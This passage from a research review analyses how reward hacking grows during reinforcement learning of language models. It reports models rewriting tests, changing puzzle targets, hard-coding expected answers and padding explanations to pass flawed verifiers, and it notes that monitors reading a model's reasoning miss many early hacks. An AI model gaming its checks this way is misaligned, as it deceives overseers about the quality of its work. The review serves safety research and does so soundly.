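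This growth is surprising if we look at one puzzle at a time. Under policy-gradient training, the more common of two equally rewarded responses gains on the other, so a hack at 1.2% should lose to a more common honest solution. But o4-mini cheated on puzzles it couldn't solve, and the models it taught may also have hacked mostly where honest solutions were scarce. The same rewritten test also works on every puzzle, while an honest expression works only on the puzzle it solves. *Wrong the Same Way* derives an approximation in which sharing one model across prompts pushes a hack's frequency up if the share of prompts that accept it is larger than the pass rate. Every prompt accepts a test that always passes, so the push is upward until every rollout passes.

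### Control runs for one model

The full fine-tuning set also contained about 15,400 honest solutions, so it taught the models more than hacking. To isolate the effect of the hacks, Khalifa and colleagues removed them, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest, and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero for the whole run, and honest success reached about 78%, the highest of any condition. Fewer than 200 demonstrations therefore caused the model trained on the full set to hack nearly every time.

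The team also lowered the reward for hacks in the seeded model, from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. A hack still earned more than a failed attempt but less than an honest solution. All three penalties brought the hack rate below 20%, and larger penalties lowered it more. Honest success also recovered.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the hack came from the demonstrations, grew after they had stopped, and shrank when it earned less reward. This is nearly complete evidence that a seeded hack had become self-sustaining. Neutral persistence can't explain the growth. The evidence still lacks a masked run, which is needed because penalizing hacks, unlike deleting them, also makes them less frequent.

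Countdown-Code also has no arm in which injection continues during reinforcement learning or stops partway through, so it can't show how strongly a demonstration affects the model compared with an on-policy hack (ε), or whether continued injection would have made the hack grow faster. The clean control and the penalties were used only with Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the only unseeded run had no fine-tuning, so the honest demonstrations could have caused its hacking, though this is unlikely. The paper also doesn't report how much its results vary between random seeds.

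Moya and colleagues' experiment has similar gaps, and its hacks were common from the start. In their second fine-tuning mixture, the hack rate rose from about 49% to 98%, if the verifier accepted every correct response. Countdown-Code adds evidence that a hack that starts at around 1% can take over.

### The dose changed more than the speed

Three of the smaller models took part in another experiment, in which Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of hacks among 2,000 demonstrations. They replaced honest solutions with hacks until these made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the set, so all the models trained on the same amount of data. More hacks led to earlier hacking in every model, but the final hack rates differed:

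| Model | 5% hacks | 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45% to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45% to 52% |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the dose affected only how soon the hack took over. In the two Qwen models, the lowest dose also led to a lower plateau. We would expect this if the outcome on each puzzle depends on which response is more common at the start of training, because a larger dose makes the hack the more common response on more puzzles. A model that is bad at arithmetic produces few honest solutions, so even a small dose may be enough to make the hack more common. Hack rates for each puzzle would test this explanation, but Khalifa and colleagues don't report them.

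The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B ended below 20% after fine-tuning on the full set, which had nearly 190 hacks, but at about 80% after fine-tuning on the small set, which had 100. The full set also provided far more honest practice, which may explain part of the difference. By contrast, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that a roughly constant number of poisoned training samples was enough regardless of dataset size. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their much smaller models need a higher concentration.

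Without demonstrations, Qwen2.5-3B learned to hack by itself and ended with a hack rate of about 60%. After fine-tuning on demonstrations that included 5% hacks, it ended at 19%. The honest demonstrations probably lowered the rate by teaching the model to solve more puzzles before reinforcement learning began. A team that compared only these two runs would conclude that seeding had reduced hacking.

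### Evidence of descent

The seeded and unseeded models cheated in different ways. When o4-mini cheated, it typically tampered with the test, and Qwen2.5-7B did the same in essentially all of its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no demonstrations, changed the target instead. On the puzzle with a target of 57, it computed 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and then set the target to 175.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, seeded | Qwen2.5-3B, unseeded |
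|---|---|---|
| Hack rate when sampling | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| Hacks that changed the test | 99.96% | 0% |
| Hacks that changed the target | 0.04% | 100% |

The kind of hack works like a marked variant here, although nobody planned it. A model without the demonstrations found a different trick in the same files, which suggests that Qwen2.5-7B's hacks came from the demonstrations. But the two models also differ in size, and a larger one might tend to rewrite the test anyway. The clean control is better evidence, because Qwen2.5-7B never took up hacking without the demonstrations. Its hacks were also the same kind as those in the demonstrations, which makes it less likely that the demonstrations only encouraged cheating in general.

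In addition to rewriting tests, the models hard-coded expected answers more often after reinforcement learning on the puzzles, even though that training had never rewarded this trick. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, and had a monitor check the solutions that passed the visible tests. It classed 38% of Qwen2.5-7B's as hacks after reinforcement learning, up from 3% in the original model. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. Most of these hacks hard-coded the expected answers. The monitor's agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

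Hacking that grows under one prompt can also nearly vanish under another. In one version of the experiment, the training prompt told the model about the loophole and how to use it. Hack rates approached 100% during training, but almost all of the hacking disappeared when the team tested the model without that text.

### Words that earned reward without demonstrations

In Countdown-Code, the hack was too rare to measure until fine-tuning made it more frequent. The experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) started instead from the model's existing behavior. The company, which provides computing and software for training AI, asked Llama 3.2-1B for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded it for using an arbitrary word, without showing it demonstrations or mentioning the reward in the prompt. Each run used a different word and lasted 100 updates,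 with 128 stories per update.

The last column gives M over ten updates, calculated here from the average growth in the word's odds up to the 50% mark (for "Tuesday", up to the end of the run).

| Word | Frequency before training | Updates to reach 50% | M over ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at the end) | 1.9 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 3.6 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 3.4 |
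| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 10 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 9.4 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – |

Every word that started below 50% grew, including one that initially appeared in about one story in 600. M was well above one in each case, without any injection. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe, as long as the model produces it at all. The evidence supports this down to a starting rate of 0.16%. A behavior that appears once in a million rollouts might never appear in a run of 12,800 stories, so training would have nothing to reinforce.

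### Comparing growth laws

M was roughly three times as high for "midnight" as for "copper". It would have been about the same for all the words if the rare ones had followed the same exponential takeoff as the common ones, only later, as Prime Intellect describes. We can compare the waiting times with the multiplicative rule, under which rarity doesn't affect growth, and with the GRPO equation for a behavior that is the only one to earn reward. Under that equation, rare behaviors grow more slowly, especially without the division by the standard deviation.

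Each row shows how many times longer the rarer word took to reach 50%:

| Starting frequencies compared | Observed | Multiplicative rule | GRPO equation | Without the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56% against 7.81% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.31% against 1.56% | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.16% against 0.31% | more than 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

None of the three laws fits all the data. The multiplicative rule predicts the difference between the two most common words almost exactly, but the GRPO equation does much better between "midnight" and "copper". "Tuesday" took longer than any of the laws predicts from "copper". Growth generally slows at low frequencies, as the policy-gradient equations lead us to expect, but the individual numbers are weak evidence for any particular formula.

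One reason is that the starting frequencies are very uncertain. All six percentages match whole-number counts out of 640 stories (1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535). If Prime Intellect did estimate them from 640 stories, "copper" appeared in only two, and its true frequency could be between 0.04% and 1.1%. The GRPO equation would then predict a ratio between 1.2 and more than 6 for "copper" against "midnight", so the observed ratio of 2.5 is a weak test of it. The multiplicative rule has a bigger problem, because over the same range it predicts at most 1.9, which is below the observed ratio, if the frequency of "midnight" is right.

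The rare words also tend to fit the story badly, because Prime Intellect picked the words by trial and error to range from closely related to the theme to unrelated. "Copper" fits easily, as in a copper key or copper-colored leaves, and rewarding it changed little else. To work in "Tuesday", the model had to write a different kind of story, in which "iron" became more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" declined. The need to change the story may be why "Tuesday" grew so slowly.

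Other experiments confirm that frequency isn't the only influence. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the judge favored a known quirk, and hacking began anywhere from update 68 to update 478 depending on the quirk. It began sooner with quirks that tended to appear in genuinely good answers early in training, presumably because the ordinary reward was already making them more common.

When programs could earn full reward by passing only the examples in the prompt, Deng and colleagues found that most of the wrong programs that passed were at first ordinary mistakes. Programs that plainly hard-coded the example answers were much rarer but eventually dominated. This fits the idea that hacks accepted on many prompts have an advantage, because hard-coding works on any problem with visible examples, while a mistaken algorithm passes only by luck.

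A better test of the growth laws would give the same behavior different starting frequencies. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses this kind of design for phrases that fool language-model judges. It fine-tunes a model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by phrases from 14 families, and repeats this with the shares rotated among the families. A matching control has no replacements. The paper multiplies how often the model produces a phrase by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 responses per update, a phrase that the model writes 1% of the time and the judge accepts half the time earns about 1.3 rewards per update. This product accounts for both frequency and reward. Prime Intellect compared different words, so its results can't separate these factors from how well each word fits the task.

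### When the task stops competing

Prime Intellect also tested how the intended task affects the growth of a rewarded word. The model had to write a short text that met up to nine requirements, such as using no commas or exactly five sentences. Its reward was a weighted average of its score on those requirements and a hidden bonus for the word "silver". Only the requirements varied:

| Scoring of the visible task | Score on the visible task | Updates until half the texts contained "silver" |
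|---|---|---|
| Must meet every requirement | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one requirement is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

"Silver" spread fastest when the model couldn't improve on the visible task or had no room left to. Prime Intellect attributes this to competition over a limited training signal, and the way GRPO calculates advantages would have this effect. Suppose the bonus is worth 0.2 and one of eight texts contains "silver". If all eight have the same task score, only the bonus separates them, and that text gets an advantage of +2.65. If the task scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 for reasons unrelated to the word, its average advantage falls to about 0.7.

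The experiment is too small to show how large the effect is. The two tasks with room for improvement differ by 19 updates, almost as much as the 20-update gap between the full average and the impossible task. Still, the hack spread in every condition, so a learnable task only delayed it.

Hacking increased when Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", even though "silver" contains it. The ban also ruled out many ordinary words, which limited how much the model could gain from the intended task. Telling the model not to write about metals made the hack spread sooner. Use of "silver" began to rise rapidly after 41 updates with that instruction and 64 without it. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the rise began after 53 updates instead of 66. The instruction may have made metal-related words more likely by mentioning metals.

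*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found the opposite effect in programming, where easier training problems slowed hacking and reduced it overall. The difference remained when the runs were extended from 400 to 800 updates, so the easier problems did more than delay the hack.

These results are compatible because the hacks differ in whether they compete with honest solutions. "Silver" earns a bonus on top of the task score, so a text can earn both, and once every text gets full marks for the task, only the word can increase the reward. A program that rewrites its tests usually replaces an honest solution and earns the same reward, so the hack has little or no advantage when honest solutions are common. Deng and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why training on easy problems first made hacking appear earlier. That order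 leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct programs compete with the hack.

### Documents about hacking

Documents that discuss reward hacking without giving examples of it can also make hacking more common. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic with two sets of such documents. One set described a fictional world where the company's model Claude always hacks its reward when it can, and the other described a world where it never does.

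The team trained several pretrained models on these documents. In Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the share of responses containing a hack rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. For each set, all but one of the other models changed in the same direction as Haiku. More blatant cheating remained very rare. After a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, Haiku tried to overwrite tests in 0.09% of coding tasks if it had been trained on the documents that predicted hacking, compared with 0.02% if it had been trained on neither set.

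Later, more realistic training removed the test overwriting, but some of the milder effects survived. These were generally larger after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning replaces the model's habits with outside text, while reinforcement learning works with what the model already produces.

In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models until the models rarely reasoned about reward, then trained them with a grader that accepted hacks. Hacking increased in all of them, including those that hadn't read the documents. But the models that had read about a reward-hacking Claude reasoned about maximizing reward far more often. The documents' effect was nearly invisible before reinforcement learning and appeared once training rewarded hacks. The documents contained no demonstrations of hacks, so an engineer who searched the training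 data for demonstrations would not have found them.

### Qwen and GPT-OSS models

Some rewarded hacks grow too slowly to be useful to researchers. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole and trained Qwen3 models on them with reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that the tests had missed.

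The group then switched to fine-tuning, training models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of hack and testing them on the other 13. When asked to exploit the new loopholes, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, each exploited about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS-20B hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen3-32B in fewer than 5%.

EleutherAI suspects that hacking grew slowly in the Qwen runs because these models don't readily carry it over to new problems. However, the contrast between Qwen and GPT-OSS comes from fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that GPT-OSS would have learned faster from reward. Qwen3 models also aren't resistant to hacking in general, since the seeded Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code adopted it almost completely. The loopholes may matter as much as the model, because each of EleutherAI's verifiers accepted only its own kind of hack, whereas the rewritten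 test in Countdown-Code worked on every puzzle.

In a follow-up on GPT-OSS-20B, EleutherAI looked at how the model reasoned as fine-tuning made hacks more common. Early on, most hacks seemed accidental. In 62.5% of the 56 hacks at training step 15, the model's reasoning didn't mention cheating, exploiting or anything similar, and the program happened to trigger the loophole. By step 44, the reasoning lacked such words in only 16.7% of 192 hacks. If hacks begin the same way in reinforcement learning, a monitor that searches the model's reasoning for an intention to cheat would miss many of the first hacks that reward reinforces.

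## Rewarded errors that did not grow, and why results differ

In Countdown-Code, rewriting the test spread to nearly every response, but other wrong answers earn full reward for hundreds of updates without becoming more common relative to honest ones. Researchers disagree about whether a trained model only inherits its hacking from its starting model or reinforcement learning amplifies it. The most careful evidence for inheritance comes from ordinary programming mistakes.

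### Weak tests for short programs

MBPP, a standard set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and wrong programs often pass them. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used the two test sets for a controlled comparison and registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

Both arms trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small open coding model, with GRPO on the same 250 exercises. Each arm had five random seeds, 400 updates and no KL penalty. One arm rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and the other rewarded them for passing the extra tests instead. A program in the first arm counted as wrongly accepted if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Training included no demonstrations of such programs.

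Wrongly accepted programs made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and the trend was indistinguishable from zero. The share was similar before training, when 15.3% of the model's programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models. The share stayed flat in Llama-3.2-1B and fell slightly in deepseek-coder-1.3b.

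These are shares of the accepted programs. The pass rate rose during training, so wrongly accepted programs could have become slightly more common among all rollouts, with M slightly above one, even though their share of accepted programs stayed flat. Reward made both rightly and wrongly accepted programs more common and failures less common, while the ratio between the two accepted kinds stayed flat. The KL-regularized optimum also leaves this ratio unchanged, although these runs had no KL penalty. The transition that Rad and colleagues derived instead predicts a decline in the wrong programs' share, because the original tests still accept right programs more often than wrong ones, but that decline can be too slow to notice in 400 updates.

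The models also made these mistakes before training. Zhang sampled all three untrained models on 11 exercises where errors persisted through training. On nine of these (seven or ten under other ways of averaging), the typical wrong output made up at least as large a share of the untrained models' wrongly accepted programs as of the trained models'. On the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so training had not converged on one trick.

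About half of the programs counted as wrongly accepted were not wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 from the main experiment and confirmed errors in 47.6% of them (interval 36% to 61%). Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests. For one exercise, 48 of the 102 extra tests expected the output of a buggy reference solution. Confirmed errors alone showed no growth either, and their share could have risen by at most about one percentage point over the run.

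This lack of growth is surprising because in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was wrong, so training reinforced only mistakes in those groups. But on the exercises where this happened most, the share of accepted programs that were wrong had little room to rise. Where every accepted program from the untrained model had been wrong, about 95% of accepted programs were still wrong during training, compared with about 2% on exercises with no measured weakness in the tests.

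The weak tests did little measurable harm to the model's ability. On 292 new problems, the model trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than the one trained without them. The upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points (one-sided, 95%), half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. However, training had raised accuracy by only about two points, so the weak tests could still have removed roughly a third of that gain. On the new MBPP exercises with weak original tests, training with the extra tests gave a score 1.6 points higher for the Qwen model but 1.4 points lower for deepseek-coder.

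To test whether growth needed more time, Zhang started new 800-update runs of the deepseek and Llama models, with three seeds per arm. Groups in which only wrong programs passed did not become more common. The deepseek runs could reliably have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 updates. The Llama runs were much less informative, because they would have missed a four-point rise over the whole run about 63% of the time. Both sets of runs reused the same 250 exercises. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, so the results provide little evidence about larger models or long tasks.

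### Random and systematic errors

There is also evidence that training tolerates random verifier errors, though random errors are a poor model of a hack. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and inverted the test results for randomly selected groups. With 20% of groups inverted, the validation score was within one point of the score with clean tests, though the interval ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

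Inverting a group's rewards turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A. At p = 20%, the average advantage keeps its sign but shrinks by 40%. A wrong program that benefits from an inversion once will usually fail the next time, so no error is rewarded consistently enough for the model to learn it. Plesner and colleagues say that these experiments don't model persistent blind spots in a verifier, which are what a hack exploits.

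Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on their decimal sums and sorted the results into three outcomes. In a delay, the model gets close to the accuracy it would have reached with a clean verifier, but takes longer. In a plateau, it stalls well below that accuracy, and in a collapse, it loses the ability it had. The table gives accuracy on new sums after training.

| Error in the verifier | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Outcome |
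|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 85.6% | – |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 87.4% | 82.2% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 93.0% | 85.2% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 54.3% | 69.2% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 54.3% | 64.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 2.0% | 0.6% | Collapse |

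Systematic rejection of right answers did little lasting damage because the models learned to avoid it. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then learned addition, though later than usual.

A verifier that systematically accepts wrong answers is more dangerous, but the errors it rewards don't always grow. In OLMo, responses containing "reason step by" or "let me verify" were both slightly worse than average at the start. When the verifier accepted every response with "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of responses at the start, the phrase spread, the model ended up repeating its prompt, and accuracy fell to 2%. When it instead accepted every response with "let me verify", which started at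 5.9%, the model stopped using the phrase and reached 89% accuracy. In the other runs with such phrases, the more common ones also tended to spread and the rarer ones to fade.

A rare phrase could still spread if it appeared with correct answers. "Add the first" was initially in 5.1% of responses, and rewarding it raised that share to 72%, where it leveled off. The model had learned the phrase together with correct arithmetic.

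Two further results show how a rewarded error can fail to start. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier's flaw had no effect on it. When the verifier accepted responses with "python" only half the time, the original models didn't exploit the word, and training went almost as well as with a clean verifier.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found a similar split in a different task. A model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, by naming the request features that mattered. Because the policy was a small program, the team could compute exactly which features mattered and score every explanation.

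One flawed verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Naming every feature always passes that check, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three determined the decision. Its score from the flawed verifier reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.87. Random errors in reading the explanations only weakened the training signal.

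Arunkumar and colleagues could predict which verifiers would lead to padding by testing them on prepared explanations before training. The size of the damage varied between models and training setups, and none of the five hypotheses they had registered in advance accounted for the variation.

### One wrong answer on many prompts

A verifier flaw may accept a wrong answer on one prompt or on all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* varies only this and keeps the verifier's error rate fixed. Each of the 64 prompts asks for the product of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible answers are the 100 strings from 00 to 99. With so few answers, the team could compute every probability exactly instead of sampling.

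On each prompt, the verifier accepts the right answer and one wrong string. At one extreme, every prompt has its own wrong string, and at the other, all 64 share the same one. Either way, the verifier accepts one in 99 wrong answers on every prompt, so an ordinary audit of its error rate would not distinguish these cases.

The model was a tiny transformer, and its fine-tuning data included some of the accepted wrong strings, so this is a seeded hack. The hack fraction is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, computed for each prompt and then averaged. It was 12.8% before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it was 2.5% when each wrong string worked on one prompt and 16.0% when a single string worked on all 64 prompts. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

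The drop to 2.5% is reliable. The 16.0% figure is the mean of ten widely scattered runs whose median is below the starting level, so it is not reliable evidence of a rise. Larger learning rates produced much clearer growth.

### How prompts push a shared answer up or down

The explanation begins with the advantage. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the prompt's pass rate, V. Suppose some prompts accept the wrong answer "37":

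1. On a prompt that accepts "37", the answer's advantage is 1 − V, so the update makes it more probable.
2. On a prompt that rejects "37", its advantage is −V, so the update makes it less probable.
3. All prompts use the same parameters, so an update on one prompt also changes the probability of "37" on the others.
4. The model has to produce "37" on a prompt for that prompt to push it either way, so prompts where it is common push harder.

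If 16 of the 64 prompts accept the wrong answer "37", all prompts count equally and the pass rate is 20%, "37" becomes more common because the upward push (16 × 0.8 = 12.8) exceeds the downward push (48 × 0.2 = 9.6). Once the pass rate reaches 50%, the pushes are 8 and 24, so "37" becomes rarer. An error can therefore spread early in training and fade later without any change in the verifier.

The general version gives each prompt a weight. For the effect on prompt x, the weight of prompt x′ is

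$$w_{x'} = \kappa_{xx'}\,\pi(h\mid x')$$

where π(h | x′) is the probability of the wrong answer h on prompt x′, and κ measures how much an update on h there changes the probability of h on x. Adding up the pushes gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(h\mid x) = \frac{W}{N}\,(u_{\text{eff}} - V)$$

where N is the number of prompts, W is the sum of the weights, and u_eff is the share of that sum on prompts that accept h. These pushes make the wrong answer more common when the weighted share of accepting prompts exceeds the pass rate. To gain on the right answer as well, it has to grow faster than the right answer does from its own reward.

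The condition rests on strong assumptions:

- The pass rate is the same on every prompt.
- Training takes very small gradient steps, unlike Adam.
- The weights are positive. In the experiment, 13% of the values of κ were negative.
- Right answers on different prompts don't help one another.
- Updates on other answers don't affect h. In fact, the effects that the formula leaves out were about as large as the ones it includes.

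The formula still works better than one might expect. The team compared it with the exact push from other prompts, computed at several points in training. It got the direction right for 93% of the averages over prompts and 70% of individual prompts. A simpler version that treats all prompts alike was right for 53% of individual prompts, barely better than chance.

The weights matter for seeding because demonstrations determine where the model produces the hack. In the main experiment, the demonstrations showed each wrong string only on prompts that accepted it. When 16 of the 64 prompts accepted a string, those 16 held 68% of the model's total probability for it. In a separate test, the demonstrations showed the same string on all 64 prompts, and the team varied which prompts accepted it. The rejecting prompts then had a strong effect, and the string became less likely whenever at least half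 the prompts rejected it. Developers who keep only demonstrations that pass the verifier, as Khalifa and colleagues did, teach the hack on exactly the prompts that will reward it.

### Separate parameters and learning rates

Training on one prompt affects behavior on other prompts through shared parameters, so this effect vanishes when each prompt has its own copy of the model. In the shared model, each doubling of the number of prompts that accepted a wrong string raised the final hack fraction by 2.1 percentage points on average. With separate copies, the increase was 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When all 64 prompts accepted the same string, using separate copies reduced hacking by 9 points and kept 95.9% accuracy.

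The learning rate determines whether hacking ends above or below its starting level. The table shows the change in the hack fraction, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs with Adam.

| Learning rate | Wrong string works on one prompt | Wrong string works on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |

Hacking ended higher in the right-hand column at every learning rate, but 0.003 was the only rate at which the widely accepted error clearly grew while the narrow one shrank. At 0.01 the narrow errors spread too, and accuracy with them fell to 27.5%. Sharing parameters across prompts doesn't explain that spread, since a policy with separate parameters for each prompt also hacked more at larger learning rates. With GRPO and sampled groups of eight, the widely accepted error rose by 66 points and the narrow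 ones fell by 10, so the pattern doesn't depend on computing the gradients exactly.

The number of prompts sharing an error also mattered more than the verifier's error rate. In experiments that varied both over an eightfold range, the number of prompts explained 43% of the variation in how hacks fared against right answers, while the error rate explained 12%.

### Two repairs of equal size

This matters for a team that can fix only some of its verifier's errors. In another experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong strings on each of 64 prompts, one shared by all the prompts and one unique to each. One repair removed the shared string, and the other removed all 64 unique strings. Each repair eliminated 64 pairs of a prompt and a wrong answer, so an audit that counts errors would rate them equally.

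At a learning rate of 0.001, final accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared string and 90.9% after removing the narrow strings. At 0.003, accuracy was higher after removing the shared string in nine of ten runs, and the gap averaged 38 points (interval 22 to 55). The training pass rate did not reveal this gap, since it was at least 97.3% after either repair. Not all of the gap comes from sharing, because a policy with separate parameters also showed a gap of 6 points.

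Egashira and colleagues also tried using a correct verifier for some of the updates. Using it for one update in ten mostly prevented the plateaus but only slowed the collapse with "python". Preventing that collapse required a correct verifier in every second update. In most cases the models kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### A hypothesis about the disagreement

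*Wrong the Same Way* offers its result as a possible reason why studies of real language models disagree. The mistakes in Zhang's study each pass the weak tests of one exercise, whereas rewriting the test in Countdown-Code works on every puzzle. A trick that works everywhere should spread, while mistakes that work only on single exercises should struggle to. EleutherAI's slow-growing hacks and the hard-coded answers in Deng and colleagues' runs fit the same pattern.

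Nobody has measured the weighted share of accepting prompts in any of these studies, and the mechanism fits Zhang's results only loosely. It predicts that narrow errors will decline, but their share stayed flat in two of the three models. By a rough calculation, even a broader habit, such as careless handling of unusual inputs, should have become rarer unless the carelessness occurred mainly where the tests were weak. The untrained Qwen model revealed weak tests in 77 of the 250 exercises, or 31%, while the pass rate in training was around 60%.

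The studies also differ in ways unrelated to how widely a hack works. Countdown-Code used demonstrations and mostly larger models, and a model that uses its hack does so instead of attempting the task. In the multiplication experiment, a shared error is one identical string, whereas two programs can contain the same error without sharing a line of code.

Similarity between hacks and honest work could explain the contrast too. Moya and colleagues derive a condition for hacks to gain on correct responses, assuming small gradient steps and a verifier that accepts every correct response:

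$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in parameter space that most increase the probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses, respectively, and q is the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The term with q is never negative and grows as hacks become common, so rewarding a common hack helps it spread further. Whether a rare hack spreads depends mostly on the other term, which is positive when learning to pass honestly also favors hacks over correct responses.

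If reinforcing hacks changes the parameters in nearly the same way as reinforcing correct responses, s_H and s_G almost coincide. Both terms are then close to zero, and the share of hacks stays where it started. This may be true of a program that fails only on an unusual input, because it resembles a correct program in almost every token, unlike a program that rewrites its test. Unlike the number of accepting prompts, this explanation predicts the flat share that Zhang found, but nobody has measured these directions in Zhang's models either.

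Both explanations are testable. Zhang released the rollouts, and *Wrong the Same Way* suggests using them to estimate the weighted share of accepting prompts. A new experiment could distinguish between the explanations by seeding one coding model with two hacks at the same rate, a subtle mistake that passes on most exercises and a blatant trick that passes on only a few. The subtle mistake should spread if the number of accepting prompts matters more, but its share should barely move if similarity to honest work matters more.

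## When a threshold of one applies to reward hacking

If reward hacking worked like an epidemic, a seeded hack would fade after the demonstrations stopped if M was below one, and spread if M was above one. The argument for this has five premises:

1. A rare hack grows in proportion to its frequency, so growth per hack is the same at 0.1% as at 4%.
2. M is steady over the period studied.
3. Injection adds hacks without changing M.
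4. The model samples the hack often enough for averages to govern the outcome.
5. Only a reward advantage makes the hack grow.

Part of the conclusion is true by definition, since an M above one means that the hack's odds are rising. The premises matter for the stronger claim that a team can measure M once, at one hack rate, and predict what will happen at other rates and later in the run.

### Growth in proportion to frequency

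Under ordinary policy-gradient training, growth per hack shrinks toward zero as the hack becomes rare. The words Prime Intellect planted roughly fit this pattern. Gupta and Joshi also report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the damage from a rewarded trigger tracked the trigger's advantage multiplied by its initial frequency.

The best reply is that a hack's rarity changes the speed of its growth but not the direction. A hack that spreads at 4% frequency because it earns more reward than the alternatives also spreads at 0.1%, only more slowly. The threshold can therefore still apply even though the premise is false.

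However, M measured at one hack rate can't reliably forecast how long a hack will last, because M can change as the hack rate falls. Suppose M is 0.80 per update at a hack rate of 4%, because the hack earns less reward than the alternatives. If M stayed at 0.80, 40 hacks per 1,000 rollouts would fall to about four after ten updates and to practically none after 100. If the fractional decline per update (1 − M) is instead proportional to the hack rate, about 12 remain after ten updates and nearly two after 100.

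### A steady multiplier

M can change a lot within a short run. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the share of texts containing the word "silver" stayed near zero for a while, then climbed to about half in roughly 20 updates. The differences in bonus within each group, which provide the training signal for the word, were largest within two updates of that point. An estimate of M from the flat early phase would have been far too low.

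The verifier's error rate can also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. If detection fell like this during a training run, a growing share of wrong answers would earn reward, although nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

M can cross one even if the verifier stays the same, because as the pass rate rises, the combined effect of training on other prompts can start to suppress the hack. Withdrawal tests could then show the hack spreading near the start of the run and fading near the end. Harder problems late in the run could reverse this change by lowering the pass rate.

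Epidemiologists have a similar difficulty with R, so they re-estimate it every week. A team can do the same with M, but to forecast the rest of the run, the team also has to predict the pass rate and account for the order of the problems.

### Injection that only adds hacks

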